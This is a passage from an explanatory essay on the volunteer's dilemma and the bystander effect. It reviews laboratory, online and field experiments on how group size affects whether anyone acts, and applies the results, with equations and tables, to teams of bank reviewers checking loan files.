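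Although its noise term can be adjusted to fit the data, the model still rules out some results. In the volunteer's dilemma, the volunteering rate has to lie between the ordinary equilibrium and one half, whatever the amount of noise. Goeree and Holt also find a shift towards one half in an experiment by Sundali, Rapoport and Seale, in which players decided whether to enter a market with limited room. Players entered more often than the equilibrium rate when that rate was below one half, and less often when it was above.

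Jury experiments provide a closer parallel. When conviction requires a unanimous vote, a single vote to acquit saves an innocent defendant, much as a single check can save the loan applicant. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that, in equilibrium, larger juries convict innocent defendants more often because each juror with evidence of innocence is less likely to vote to acquit. Goeree and Holt report that laboratory jurors voted strategically, but larger juries did not produce the predicted increase in wrongful convictions.

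### Players who volunteer much more than others

The model so far treats all players as alike, apart from momentary noise. If everyone in the groups of three had volunteered with probability 50%, about 96% of them would have volunteered between 6 and 14 times out of 20. Goeree and colleagues found that individual rates varied substantially more than chance alone would produce.

They tried two explanations. In one, each player gets a personal "warm glow" from volunteering, an extra payoff that can be large, small or negative. In the other, players differ in how much they mind volunteering when somebody else has also volunteered. Under the second explanation, a reviewer may be willing to spend ten minutes on a file but resent finding out that a colleague has already read it.

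Both models allow some people to volunteer persistently more than others, and both still imply lower rates in larger groups. It is harder to say how strong these feelings were, because Bland re-estimated the two models and got noticeably different values. The likely reason is an error in the published code, which adds the payoff for having no volunteer where the chapter's formula subtracts it. The simpler model behind the first table does not have this problem.

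In fixed teams, persistent differences like these would concentrate the failures among teams of reluctant volunteers, as in the bank example.

### A single decision in groups of up to a hundred

In many experiments people play only once, which is closer to how strangers meet. Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, tested groups of 2 to 101 with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 50. The volunteer rate fell from 65% in pairs to 43% in groups of five and 25% in groups of seven. Larger groups showed no clear trend, with rates of 35% for nine people, 30% for 21, 20% for 51 and 35% for 101. The equilibrium rate for the largest group is below 1%.

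In Goeree and Holt's table of Franzen's results, the probability that nobody volunteers is 12% in pairs and rounds to 0% in groups of 21 or more. The equilibrium probabilities are 25% and almost 50%, respectively. But the 203 participants were spread over eight group sizes, so too few were assigned to groups of 101 to fill even one. The probabilities in the table match (1 − p)^n, where p is the volunteer rate and n is the group size. Darley and Latané used the same formula for their hypothetical groups of bystanders.

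With about 25 people at each group size, the variation among the larger groups could easily be chance, since the difference between 20% and 35% is about four people. Sources disagree about whether Franzen's participants were actually paid. Kopányi-Peuker, an economist who ran a larger experiment of her own, writes that they answered a questionnaire and received payment afterwards, whereas *Let George Do It*, a paper on altruism in groups of two to eight, lists the payments as hypothetical.

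In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) assembled real groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100 by linking laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. The 648 participants had just finished an unrelated experiment on asset prices and did not know another would follow. Everyone in a group earned €10 if at least one member volunteered and nothing otherwise. Volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. Participants knew the size of their group, answered questions to confirm they understood the rules, and had two minutes to make their one decision.

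| Group size | Volunteered at €5 | Equilibrium at €5 | Volunteered at €8 | Equilibrium at €8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

In groups of three at the lower cost, people volunteered almost exactly as often as in equilibrium. In all other conditions they volunteered more often than in equilibrium, and much more often in the largest groups. At least one person volunteered in 67% of the three-person groups at the lower cost and 41% at the higher cost, compared with all 16 of the larger groups.

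This perfect record makes the larger groups look somewhat safer than they were. If people in groups of 15 volunteer 11% of the time, as they did at the higher cost, about 17% of such groups should have no volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker had only six of these groups, so there was about a one in three chance that all six would have at least one volunteer.

She describes the effect of group size as non-monotonic, meaning that the volunteer rate did not fall steadily as groups grew. The clearest rise, at the higher cost, was from 11% in groups of 15 to 23% in the group of 39. But that 23% was only nine people, and the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.08). The rest of the data are consistent with a drop between small and medium-sized groups followed by a roughly constant rate. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence that volunteering stops falling than that it rises again.

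The floor in the quantal response model would produce a constant rate of volunteering in large groups. *Yes, I'll do it* (2019), the published version of the study, includes a comparison with that model. A rough calculation shows that one level of noise can't easily explain all the results. If the floor is 21% when volunteering costs €5, μ must be about €3.80. The floor at €8 should then be about 11%, yet 18% volunteered in the largest group and 23% in the group of 39. With the same μ, 41% of people in the low-cost groups of three should also volunteer, ten percentage points more than did.

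The cost of volunteering hardly mattered in large groups. Raising it from €5 to €8 significantly reduced volunteering only in groups of three. Participants may have been following a rule of thumb, such as doing the responsible thing or leaving it to others, without weighing the cost carefully. Economics students volunteered less often and women more often, even after Kopányi-Peuker controlled for group size and cost.

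Differences in cost within a group may have a stronger effect. Kopányi-Peuker, reviewing earlier work, cites an experiment by Healy and Pate (2018) with unequal costs and groups of two or six, in which people volunteered less when their cost was higher. This supports Diekmann's doubts about the equilibrium in which the player with the lowest cost volunteers least. It is also encouraging for a team where one reviewer can check a file much faster than the others.

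### From pressing a button to reading a file

Whether these results would apply to reviewers depends on why people in large groups volunteered so often. In Kopányi-Peuker's group of 103, about 22 people each gave up €5 when one would have been enough. Someone trying to maximise her expected earnings would have volunteered only if she thought there was at least a 50% chance that none of the other 102 would. At the actual volunteer rate, that chance was less than one in a billion.

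Some volunteers in the laboratory may have pressed the button by mistake. A mistaken press still counts, because the whole group gets the benefit either way. But checking a loan file means reading it for ten minutes, which nobody does by accident. The nearest equivalent in an office is signing an unread file, which doesn't help the applicant. If random errors keep the volunteer rate up in experiments, large teams of reviewers should expect little protection from them, and errors such as forgetting a file would further lower the chance that anyone checks.

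Carelessness probably doesn't explain everything. In Goeree and colleagues' experiment, some people volunteered consistently more than others over 20 decisions, which looks more like a difference in attitude. They may have volunteered out of kindness, but volunteering in a group that already has 21 volunteers makes nobody better off, so the kindness would have to involve satisfaction from the act itself. Reviewers who take pride in reading every file may well have the same motive.

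Kopányi-Peuker asked participants afterwards about their reasons. Volunteers agreed more strongly with having wanted to guarantee themselves some earnings than with having wanted to make everybody better off. Those who did not volunteer mostly said they had expected others to do it. Both groups denied ignoring what other people might do. These replies are only suggestive, since she did not pay for accurate answers, but they are consistent with participants thinking about what others would do and reaching very different conclusions.

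A cautious reviewer might check for the same reason, to be certain that somebody has. Her caution would be less likely to last if it rested on a wrong belief about her colleagues. Participants in the one-shot experiments could not correct their beliefs, but a reviewer who spends a year in a team of fifteen may learn that her checks are almost always unnecessary. Kopányi-Peuker suggests that with repetition, people might volunteer less, or a few might end up volunteering every time while the rest never do. Goeree and colleagues' players had 20 chances to learn and still volunteered more than the equilibrium rate in the larger groups, though 20 quick decisions are few compared with a reviewer's thousands of files.

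The amounts at stake also matter, because the floor depends on the cost relative to the noise. When the cost is 2.5 times μ, as in the earlier example, the floor is 7.6%, and doubling the cost lowers it to 0.7%. Laboratory players who can lose only a few euros, once, have little reason to resist a passing impulse to volunteer. A reviewer with a daily quota feels the loss of every ten minutes she spends on a file, and after months in the job she is likely to have settled habits. Both would make noise a smaller influence on her choices and bring a large team closer to the ordinary equilibrium.

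In all these games people also had to choose without seeing what others did. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for someone to volunteer, and the round ended as soon as one person did. About 84% of groups got a volunteer, but in roughly two-thirds of those the volunteer waited until the last moments. Reviewers who can see that a file is still unopened might similarly wait until just before the letter is due to go out, leaving little time to read the file properly.

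The overall picture had not changed by September 2025, when *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) summarised the experimental evidence. Ginzburg concludes that experiments support the prediction that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but typically fail to show that larger groups are less likely to have a volunteer. He offers a new explanation but no new experiment. In the classic game, anyone who volunteers is certain to provide the benefit. In Ginzburg's model, people choose how much effort to make, and more effort only raises their chance of success.

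He developed the model for voters who look for a fact and share it if they find it, which is close to what reviewers do when looking for an error. If each minute of searching costs the same, a reviewer should keep going until one more minute is worth just what it costs. She gains from that minute only if nobody has found the error so far and she then finds it. In equilibrium, therefore, the cost of a minute equals the probability that nobody finds the error, times her chance of finding it in the next minute if she hasn't already, times what finding it is worth to her.

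In a larger group, each person searches for less time. If the error is easy to find, most people who find it do so almost immediately, so the chance of finding it per minute is highest at the start. People who stop earlier stop while that chance is still high, so the probability that nobody finds the error must be lower for the equation to hold. If the error is hard to find, the chance per minute is low at first and rises as the reviewer gets to know the file. Everyone in a larger group then stops before the search becomes productive, and the probability that nobody finds the error goes up.

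On this account, adding reviewers would help if the applicant's severance payment were on the first page of his file, but could do harm if reviewers had to compare several months of bank statements to notice it. The laboratory games cannot show whether reviewers behave this way, because volunteers in those games only had to press a button, and pressing it always worked.

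## Groups in which some people would not check even alone

The comparisons so far between one reviewer and several overstate how reliably a lone reviewer checks. In the theory, she checks every file because her stake in the decision outweighs the effort of checking. The laboratory games paid every player enough that volunteering was worthwhile for anyone playing alone. But a real bank also employs some people who would not check a file even if they were its only reviewer. They may care little about wrong refusals, or be so far behind on other work that they can't spare ten minutes for the file. If such a person is the only reviewer, nobody checks, so adding a second reviewer can only help.

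Campos-Mercade extends the volunteer's dilemma to include people who would not act even if they were alone. In the model, a share γ of the population, the willing share, would act if alone because their stake is larger than the cost of acting. The others have a stake smaller than the cost, so they never act in a group of any size. Everybody knows γ and their own type, but not which of their colleagues are willing.

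### How willing reviewers respond to unwilling colleagues

As in the original game, Campos-Mercade looks for an equilibrium in which all willing people behave alike. Let σ be the probability that a willing reviewer checks a given file. A colleague chosen at random then checks it with probability γσ, since she must both be willing and choose to check.

A willing reviewer is indifferent between checking and skipping under the original condition, with γσ in place of p:

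(1 − γσ)^(n−1) = r,

where r is a willing reviewer's cost ratio. Solving for σ gives σ = (1 − r^(1/(n−1)))/γ. A rate cannot exceed 1. If γ is no higher than 1 − r^(1/(n−1)), a willing reviewer does at least as well by checking even when every willing colleague does, so all of them check every file.

When some reviewers are unwilling to check, the willing ones check more often, which keeps the group's average checking rate the same as if everyone were willing. This holds as long as the willing share is at least as large as that rate. With three reviewers and a cost ratio of 0.25, the rate is 50%. If 60% of reviewers are willing, they each check 83% of files, and if 50% are willing, they check every file. In both cases, 12.5% of files go unchecked, the same as when everyone is willing.

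When the share of willing reviewers, γ, is below 50%, they already check every file. A file then goes unchecked whenever the group of n reviewers contains no willing member, which has probability (1 − γ)^n. The table gives the probability that nobody checks for a cost ratio of 0.25.

| Willing share | 1 reviewer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% |
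| 90% | 10% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% |
| 80% | 20% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% |
| 60% | 40% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% |
| 30% | 70% | 49.0% | 34.3% | 24.0% | 17.7% | 21.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 81.0% | 72.9% | 65.6% | 59.0% | 34.9% |

When 60% of reviewers are willing to check, the best group size is three. Adding a second and a third reviewer makes it more likely that somebody in the group is willing. With a fourth, the willing members leave so many files to one another that more go unchecked than in a group of three. The turning point is where γ = 1 − r^(1/(n−1)), or n = 1 + ln r / ln(1 − γ), which is 2.5 in this row. If only 10% are willing, the best size is 15, and even then nobody checks 23% of files.

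### The willing share at which one person does as well as a group

A lone reviewer leaves a file unchecked with probability 1 − γ, and a group whose willing members check only some files does so with probability r^(n/(n−1)). These are equal when

γ* = 1 − r^(n/(n−1)).

One person is more reliable than the group when γ is above this crossover, γ*, and less reliable when it is below. At the crossover, willing members must be skipping some files. If they checked every file, the chance that nobody checks a given file would be (1 − γ)^n, which is smaller than the 1 − γ for one person. Campos-Mercade defines the group bystander effect as the lone person's chance of producing the outcome minus the group's chance.

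For three reviewers and a cost ratio of 0.25, γ* is 87.5%, so the bank would do better with one employee than with three only if more than that share of its staff would read the file when alone.

An example from Fromell and colleagues helps to explain why the willing share has to be so high. If half of all people would help when alone, three bystanders are less likely than one to provide help only if each person's rate of helping falls below 21%. The same calculation gives 63% if 95% of people would help alone. Before the group loses its advantage, each person's rate has to fall by more than half in the first population but only by about a third in the second.

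The crossover also depends on the cost ratio.

| Cost ratio of willing reviewers | Crossover for 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 10 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| 0.25 | 93.8% | 87.5% | 78.6% |
| 0.50 | 75.0% | 64.6% | 53.7% |
| 0.80 | 36.0% | 28.4% | 22.0% |

When the burden of checking is small compared with what willing people gain from it, hardly any office could be sure that enough people are willing to make a single reviewer more reliable than a group. When the burden is nearly as large as the gain, a single reviewer can be more reliable even if most people are unwilling.

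A manager who wants to use this table should be careful about one thing. It changes the cost ratio while holding the willing share fixed, but if files get longer, some people who used to be willing will no longer be. An appendix to Campos-Mercade's paper deals with this by giving each person a stake of their own, drawn from a distribution that everyone knows. Nobody randomises in this version. Each person acts if their stake is above a threshold, b*, and skips otherwise. Someone exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so

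b* × F(b*)^(n−1) = c,

where F(b*) is the share of people whose stake is below the threshold. A lone person fails to act with probability F(c), and a group with probability F(b*)^n. Campos-Mercade proves that if stakes cluster around a middle value, as in a bell curve, one person does better when the cost is low and the group does better when it is high. This reverses the pattern in the table, because a higher cost now also shrinks the willing share.

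The result depends on the stakes being clustered. Suppose instead that they are spread evenly between 0 and 40 minutes and a check takes ten. A lone reviewer skips the check when the stake is below ten minutes, which is 25% of the time. With three reviewers, that threshold rises to 25.2 minutes, so each skips 63% of the time, and all three skip 0.63³, or 25%, of the time. When stakes are evenly spread, the probability that nobody checks is the same for a group of any size as for a lone reviewer, however long a check takes, so adding reviewers would make no difference to the applicant.

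### Reviewers who check but miss the error

An employee who reads the file but overlooks the severance payment helps the applicant no more than one who never opens it. Campos-Mercade does not model this case, but a short derivation gives the same equation.

Suppose that every reviewer is willing and checks at rate σ, and that a check finds an existing error with probability d (the detection rate), independently of what colleagues find. Let b now be a reviewer's gain when somebody is sure to find any error, averaged over all files as before. Each reviewer finds an existing error with probability dσ. Her own check makes a difference only if all her colleagues fail to find the error, which has probability (1 − dσ)^(n−1), and she then succeeds, which has probability d. The check is therefore worth db(1 − dσ)^(n−1) to her. Setting this equal to its cost gives

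(1 − dσ)^(n−1) = c/(db).

The left side is the earlier expression with d in place of γ. The right side is still a cost ratio, but the cost is now divided by db, the value of her check if she had no colleagues. If certain detection is worth 67 minutes to her and a check finds 60% of errors, a lone check is worth 40 minutes and the ratio is again 0.25. The probability that an existing error gets through is then 40% with one reviewer, 16% with two, 12.5% with three, 15.7% with four and 21.4% with ten, matching the row for a willing share of 60%.

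These figures hold the ratio at 0.25. If certain detection were worth 40 minutes, a check that finds 60% of errors would be worth 24 minutes, and the ratio would rise to 0.42. Three reviewers would then miss 27% of errors, and two would miss 17%, the lowest rate for any group size. Errors in difficult files are therefore more likely to be missed, both because a check is less likely to find them and because reviewers have less reason to check. An office with both unwilling staff and imperfect checks can multiply the two rates: if 80% of staff are willing and their checks find 75% of errors, γd is 0.6.

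Whether reviewers miss errors independently matters even more here than it did for simple arithmetic. Suppose instead that all reviewers would overlook the same 40% of errors. A second check then finds nothing new, and the equilibrium condition becomes (1 − σ)^(n−1) = c/(db). When c/(db) is 0.25, errors get through 40% of the time with one reviewer, 47.5% with three and 53% with ten. The additional reviewers cannot find what the first one misses, and they make it less likely that anybody checks. Colleagues with the same training who read the same summary from the same AI system could easily come close to this case.

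### An experiment that sorted people by willingness

It is hard to test the model outside a laboratory because nobody can see who would have acted if they had been alone. Campos-Mercade therefore first measured who would. The 378 participants, in Hamburg, each had €10 and could pay €3 so that another person received €5 instead of nothing. In different rounds the recipient depended on one, two or three deciders, and one payment was enough. All participants made decisions and learned only at the end whether they had been deciders or recipients. Unlike in the games described earlier, deciders gained no money when somebody paid, so their reason to pay was concern for a stranger. Many reviewers may have much the same motive.

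Across all rounds, participants paid 56% of the time when they were the only decider, 43% in pairs and 36% in threes. If deciders act independently, the recipient's average chance of being paid rose from 56% with one decider to 68% with two and 74% with three. The model gives a reason to expect this increase, because only 231 of the participants, or 61%, paid when they first decided alone.

Campos-Mercade treated these 231 as willing and assigned them at random to pools of six. Some pools averaged five willing people and others between one and two. Participants knew how many members of their pool had paid when alone, and that their companions in the next rounds would come from that pool. The table shows how often willing participants paid.

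| Deciders | Mostly willing pool | Mostly unwilling pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 52% | 69% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |

People who decided alone paid equally often in both pools, so being among generous or selfish people did not seem to change how much they cared about the recipient. In groups, people paid less often when their companions were more likely to pay, which was the main prediction Campos-Mercade had registered in advance. The differences shrink to 12 and 16 percentage points after controlling for earlier choices, round order and session, but they remain statistically significant.

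The last column fits the model less well. Willing people in a mostly unwilling pool were unlikely to be grouped with each other, so they should have paid about as often in a group as alone. But they paid 85% of the time alone, 69% in pairs and 60% in threes. They may have overestimated how likely the others were to pay. They may also have felt less responsible because others were there, an effect that Campos-Mercade accepts from other experiments but leaves out of the main model. If reviewers react in the same way, the willing ones won't fully make up for the unwilling.

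In the last stage, participants stated what they would do for every possible number of willing people in their pool, and Campos-Mercade used the answers to calculate the recipient's chances. With six willing people in the pool, a lone decider was 18 percentage points more likely to pay than a pair and 9 points more likely than a group of three. With only one willing person, the lone decider was 19 points less likely to pay than a pair and 29 points less likely than a group of three. The lone decider became the more likely to pay at close to five willing people out of six, or 83%. At that point, willing participants paid 69% of the time alone and 39% of the time in pairs. Including the few payments by unwilling people, the recipient's chance was about 60% with one decider and 56% with two.

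These probabilities were calculated, not observed from recipients' outcomes at each mix. Asking people the same question six times with only one number changed may also encourage them to change their answer. The earlier stage avoided that problem and gave smaller differences in the same directions. They were 14 and 4 points in favour of one decider when all six were willing, and 7 and 21 points against when only one was.

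The lone decider's advantage was only half as large over groups of three as over pairs, which contradicts the model's prediction that three deciders do worse than two when everybody is willing. Campos-Mercade had decided beforehand not to compare pairs with threes, so the paper does not report whether chance could explain the difference. The result agrees with the laboratory games in which larger groups failed less often than small ones.

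### Eighty studies of people who needed help

Psychologists have run many more experiments on helping than economists have on paying for strangers. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) reviewed the psychology experiments in *The Bystander-Effect* and found that an individual is less likely to help when other people are present. Campos-Mercade used their data to compare the victim's chances of getting help in 80 studies. The victim was more likely to get help from a lone bystander in 32 studies and from a group in 48.

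A straight line fitted to the 80 results crosses zero where about 80% of lone bystanders help. Victims tended to do better with a group below that rate and with one person above it. Campos-Mercade acknowledges that the closeness to the laboratory's 83% is a coincidence, since the crossover depends on the cost ratio and the number of people, which both vary between studies. The line explains only a fifth of the variation between studies.

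The slope also has a statistical problem. The lone helping rate appears on both sides of the comparison, as the explanation and as part of the difference to be explained. Suppose 70% of people would help alone, but a small study happens to observe 85%. That study will seem to involve more willing people, and it will overstate the advantage of one bystander by 15 points. Chance errors like this produce an upward slope even if willingness has no effect. Campos-Mercade points this out, and notes that the laboratory experiment avoids the problem by measuring willingness and outcomes with separate decisions. The 80 studies are therefore better evidence that the difference can be positive or negative than that the crossover is at 80%.

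Another difficulty is that many of the older "groups" contained only one real participant. Researchers simulated the others with recordings or actors, then calculated the group's chance of helping with Darley and Latané's formula. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) separates the studies in an earlier review by Latané and Nida by whether bystanders could see one another. The percentages below are the victim's average chance of being helped.

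| Bystanders | Apart, with imagined companions | Together, in real groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 87% | 51% |
| 3 | 91% | 49% |
| 5 | 93% | 58% |

Employees who open files from a shared queue without seeing each other are like the groups in the first column, where help became more likely as the group grew. Real groups whose members could see one another showed no clear trend. Stalder suggests that people sitting apart can leave the job to others but cannot take a neighbour's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. However, each column mixes many kinds of emergency, and the rows come from different sets of studies.

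The groups in the first column were not real, so the column's figures depend entirely on the assumption that bystanders act independently. Stalder supplements them with two studies by Barron and Yechiam, who sent online requests for help to real groups. In those studies too, each person was less likely to reply in a larger group, but the sender was more likely to get a reply.

Fischer, Krueger and their co-authors found a weaker bystander effect when the other bystanders were ordinary participants than when they were accomplices told to do nothing. The effect was also weaker among people who knew each other. Experiments with passive actors may therefore exaggerate how much colleagues discourage one another from acting.

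### Waiting for somebody else to help

Campos-Mercade (2020), *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, used a timed experiment to examine whether people in groups refuse to help or only wait for someone else to do it. Of 80 participants in Copenhagen, 56 played bystanders and the rest played victims. Each victim started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to help. Each victim had one, two or four bystanders, who each chose in advance how long to wait before helping if nobody else had.

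| Bystanders | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

Most of the change in larger groups came from people waiting longer. Campos-Mercade argues that people who merely felt less responsible would have refused to help, whereas waiting makes sense for someone who still wants the victim to get help but hopes another group member will provide it.

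Victims did better in larger groups, whereas a version of the theory in which all bystanders are alike predicts that they will do worse. The paper attributes this to the roughly 30% of people who were never willing to help. Participants who refused when alone were fairly consistent, also refusing in 87% of their decisions in groups, compared with 16% for everybody else. If 30% are unwilling, a victim meets only unwilling people 30% of the time with one bystander, 9% with two and 0.8% with four. The observed shares of victims who got no help were 25%, 7% and 2%.

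Campos-Mercade considers two other reasons why larger groups could be safer. Some people might enjoy helping for its own sake, or people might make mistakes, which is what makes large groups safe in the quantal response model. No participant always helped immediately, as someone who enjoys helping would. Mistakes seem too rare, because 86% of lone bystanders chose either to help at once or never to help, the two options that make sense for someone alone.

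The failure rate with four bystanders is probably so low in large part because they have time to see whether anyone else helps. Willing people who have held back can still step in when nobody else does, so the group fails almost only when all its members are unwilling. Reviewers who must each decide once, without seeing what the others did, cannot step in later. If willing bystanders valued the victim's 20 points as highly as their own money, their cost ratio would be 0.2, and the simultaneous model gives a 12% chance that none of four would help.

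The number of victims was also small, with 56 groups of each size. The shares without help correspond to 14, 4 and 1 of these groups. When participants later repeated the game with a clock running in real time, 79%, 88% and 92% of victims got help. The order was the same, but the gain from having four bystanders was smaller.

### Street conflicts on camera

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 91% of them. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened.

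Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1, which would raise the average of 91% to about 92% with one more bystander and 96% with ten more. However, this compares different conflicts, so other differences between busy and quiet streets could be responsible. Philpot and colleagues also did not compare bystanders in groups with bystanders who were alone, so the footage cannot show whether each person is less likely to intervene when others are present.

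These figures also allow a rough check of the independence formula. About four interveners among 16 people is a rate of a little under 25% each. If everyone had acted independently at that rate, nobody would have intervened in 1% to 2% of conflicts, but nobody did in 9%. Some conflicts had far fewer than 16 bystanders, and some probably gave everyone present less reason to act. Calculations from average rates can underestimate the chance that nobody acts when people are reluctant on the same occasions, as they would be if all three employees skipped the files that arrive on Friday afternoon.

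Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming open-handed gesture as an intervention, which raises the intervention rate. But the footage was silent, so they would have missed anyone who helped only by speaking. The cameras covered nightlife and business districts, where many bystanders had probably been drinking.

Street conflicts are also poor models of a review queue because one helper is often not enough. A second person pulling fighters apart makes the first one's job easier and safer. Danger may matter too. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, the 2011 review found that the bystander effect disappears in violent or dangerous emergencies and can reverse. Fischer and colleagues link this to people recognising dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. A loan refusal letter looks the same whether the decision was right or wrong, so a reviewer has to open the file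 to find a mistake.

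## Online workers asked to rate more comments for hate speech

Unlike bystanders at a street fight, reviewers are usually paid while they decide whether to check something. The experiment closest to their situation involved a real but badly paid job. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) acted as an employer on Clickworker, a German website where firms hire people for short online tasks. They offered €0.90 for rating comments from an internet forum and did not tell workers that the job was part of an experiment.

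The comments were about pictures related to migration, refugees or cultural differences. Workers rated how hostile each comment was, whether a forum should allow it, and whether it contained things like racist insults or calls for violence. Most took between 8 and 17 minutes to rate 30 comments. Each worker then learned that her team needed exactly one volunteer to rate 30 more, so that the researchers could better judge the quality of the team's ratings. Every member would get another €0.90, but only if someone volunteered. Teams had 3, 30 or 300 members, and members could not see whether a teammate had already volunteered.

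In this volunteer's dilemma, volunteering meant doing some work, whereas laboratory players only had to press a button. The task differs somewhat from a review queue because the volunteers rated new comments rather than rechecking their teammates' decisions.

### The same rate in teams of 3 and 300

Of the 2,142 people who finished the study, 388 did not play the team game. The researchers offered 196 of them a bonus that depended only on their own choice, and asked the other 192 to do the second round for nothing. The table gives the share who volunteered. The exact team figures come from an earlier version of the article, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2022), *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size*. The last two columns are calculated from those shares.

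| Situation | Workers | Volunteered | Probability of no volunteer | Expected volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no bonus | 192 | 27.1% | 72.9% | 0.3 |
| Alone, own bonus | 196 | 68.4% | 31.6% | 0.7 |
| Team of 3 | 588 | 51.4% | 11.5% | 1.5 |
| Team of 30 | 582 | 55.2% | Almost 0% | 17 |
| Team of 300 | 584 | 52.7% | Almost 0% | 158 |

The gap between the first two rows shows that most people saw the second round as work and wanted to be paid for it. Workers in teams volunteered less often than those who could earn the bonus only by their own effort, so the chance to free ride mattered. But having 299 teammates rather than two made no significant difference. In the basic game, an equilibrium rate of 51% in teams of three implies a rate of about 5% in teams of 30 and 0.5% in teams of 300. The researchers had also predicted a fall, using a version of the game in which workers know only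 their own costs.

They had found the same result in a first experiment on the same website. *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2020) reported that 54% or 55% of workers volunteered at all three team sizes. Across the two experiments, 52.6% volunteered in teams of three and 53.2% in teams of 300. With nearly 1,000 workers at each size, a real fall of about four percentage points could have been missed by chance, but a much larger one is unlikely.

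The first experiment also contained both groups of lone workers, with identical numbers and rates, so the 2025 article evidently reused them. It therefore compares lone workers with teams that took part at a different time. This probably matters little, because the teams in the first experiment also volunteered much less often than the lone workers.

A team of three was more reliable for the employer than one person, because 31.6% of lone workers turned down the second round even when offered a bonus. If team members had volunteered as often as those workers, only 3.2% of three-person teams would have had no volunteer. They volunteered less often, which raised the figure to 11.5%, still far below the 31.6% for one person.

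The formula for independent choices is safer to use here than in most of the earlier cases. The researchers drew each worker's teammates at random when they calculated her bonus, so the teammates had no shared workload or bad afternoon that could make them all refuse together. Workers who would do the work for nothing also protected larger teams. If 27% of workers are like that, fewer than one in 10,000 teams of 30 will have none.

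The drawback of large teams is wasted work. In a team of 300, about 158 people would do a job that needs one, and the researchers planned to use only one volunteer's ratings. If the second round took as long as the average first round, 14.5 minutes, the other 157 people would waste a total of about 38 hours. Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that large teams suit an employer who only cares about finding a volunteer, and that smaller teams are better where duplicated work is a concern.

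### What workers expected of their teammates

At the end, 93% of workers correctly recalled their team's size, so a failure to notice it is unlikely to explain why they ignored it. Another possible explanation is that they misjudged how likely they were to be pivotal. The researchers asked each worker to estimate the probability that at least one teammate would volunteer, and accurate answers improved the worker's chance of a further bonus.

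| Team size | Average stated probability of another volunteer | Actual probability | Volunteering rate among workers certain of another volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 76% | 82% |
| 30 | 70% | 100% | 73% |
| 300 | 71% | 100% | 62% |

On average, workers in teams of 300 thought there was a 29% chance that nobody else would volunteer, when the true chance was practically zero. If the chance were 29%, volunteering would add 26 cents to a worker's expected earnings, compared with 35 cents at the average belief in teams of three. The mistake made the gain from volunteering look much more similar across the two team sizes than it was.

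When lone workers were offered a guaranteed bonus of 90 cents, 68% volunteered, compared with 27% when there was no bonus. If willingness rises evenly between those points, a rough estimate is that about 43% would volunteer for 35 cents and about 39% for 26 cents. The experiments could have missed a difference of four points. But both estimates are well below the 51% and 53% who actually volunteered. Misjudged pivotality may therefore explain why team size mattered so little, but not why so many people volunteered.

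The game also fails to explain who volunteered. Contrary to its prediction, workers were more likely to volunteer when they thought it more likely that someone else would. Each additional percentage point in their estimate of that chance was associated with an increase of about half a percentage point in volunteering. Most of those who were certain that someone else would volunteer also did so, as the last column of the table shows, even though they would have expected to receive the bonus anyway.

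Hillenbrand and colleagues call this conditional volunteering and suggest that people want to do what they think their co-workers are doing. In their account, workers in small teams were less confident that someone else would volunteer, but their choices were more closely tied to their beliefs, and these two differences cancel out. In the 2022 version, they suggested that people were more afraid of standing out in a small team. It seems unlikely that the two differences would balance so closely at three such different team sizes.

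The link could also run the other way, with people who have decided to volunteer assuming that others will too. One reason to suspect this is that, in teams of three, the fitted line puts the volunteering rate at only 11% among workers who expected nobody else to volunteer. If these workers believed what they said, they were in almost the same position as a lone worker with her own bonus, and 68% of lone workers accepted. More likely, many of them did not want the extra work and assumed that nobody else would either.

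An experiment that sets people's expectations for them can separate the two directions. In *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016) first surveyed people who formed their own expectations about the other player in a two-person dilemma, and found the same positive link as on Clickworker. They then told 296 other people to assume that the other player had either an 80% or a 20% chance of volunteering. Participants said they were about 23 percentage points less likely to volunteer at 80% than at 20%, a difference in the direction the game predicts. The choices were hypothetical, but the reversal makes conformity a less convincing explanation for the online workers' behaviour. Hillenbrand and colleagues acknowledge that they did not set beliefs experimentally and cannot rule out that something else influenced both beliefs and choices.

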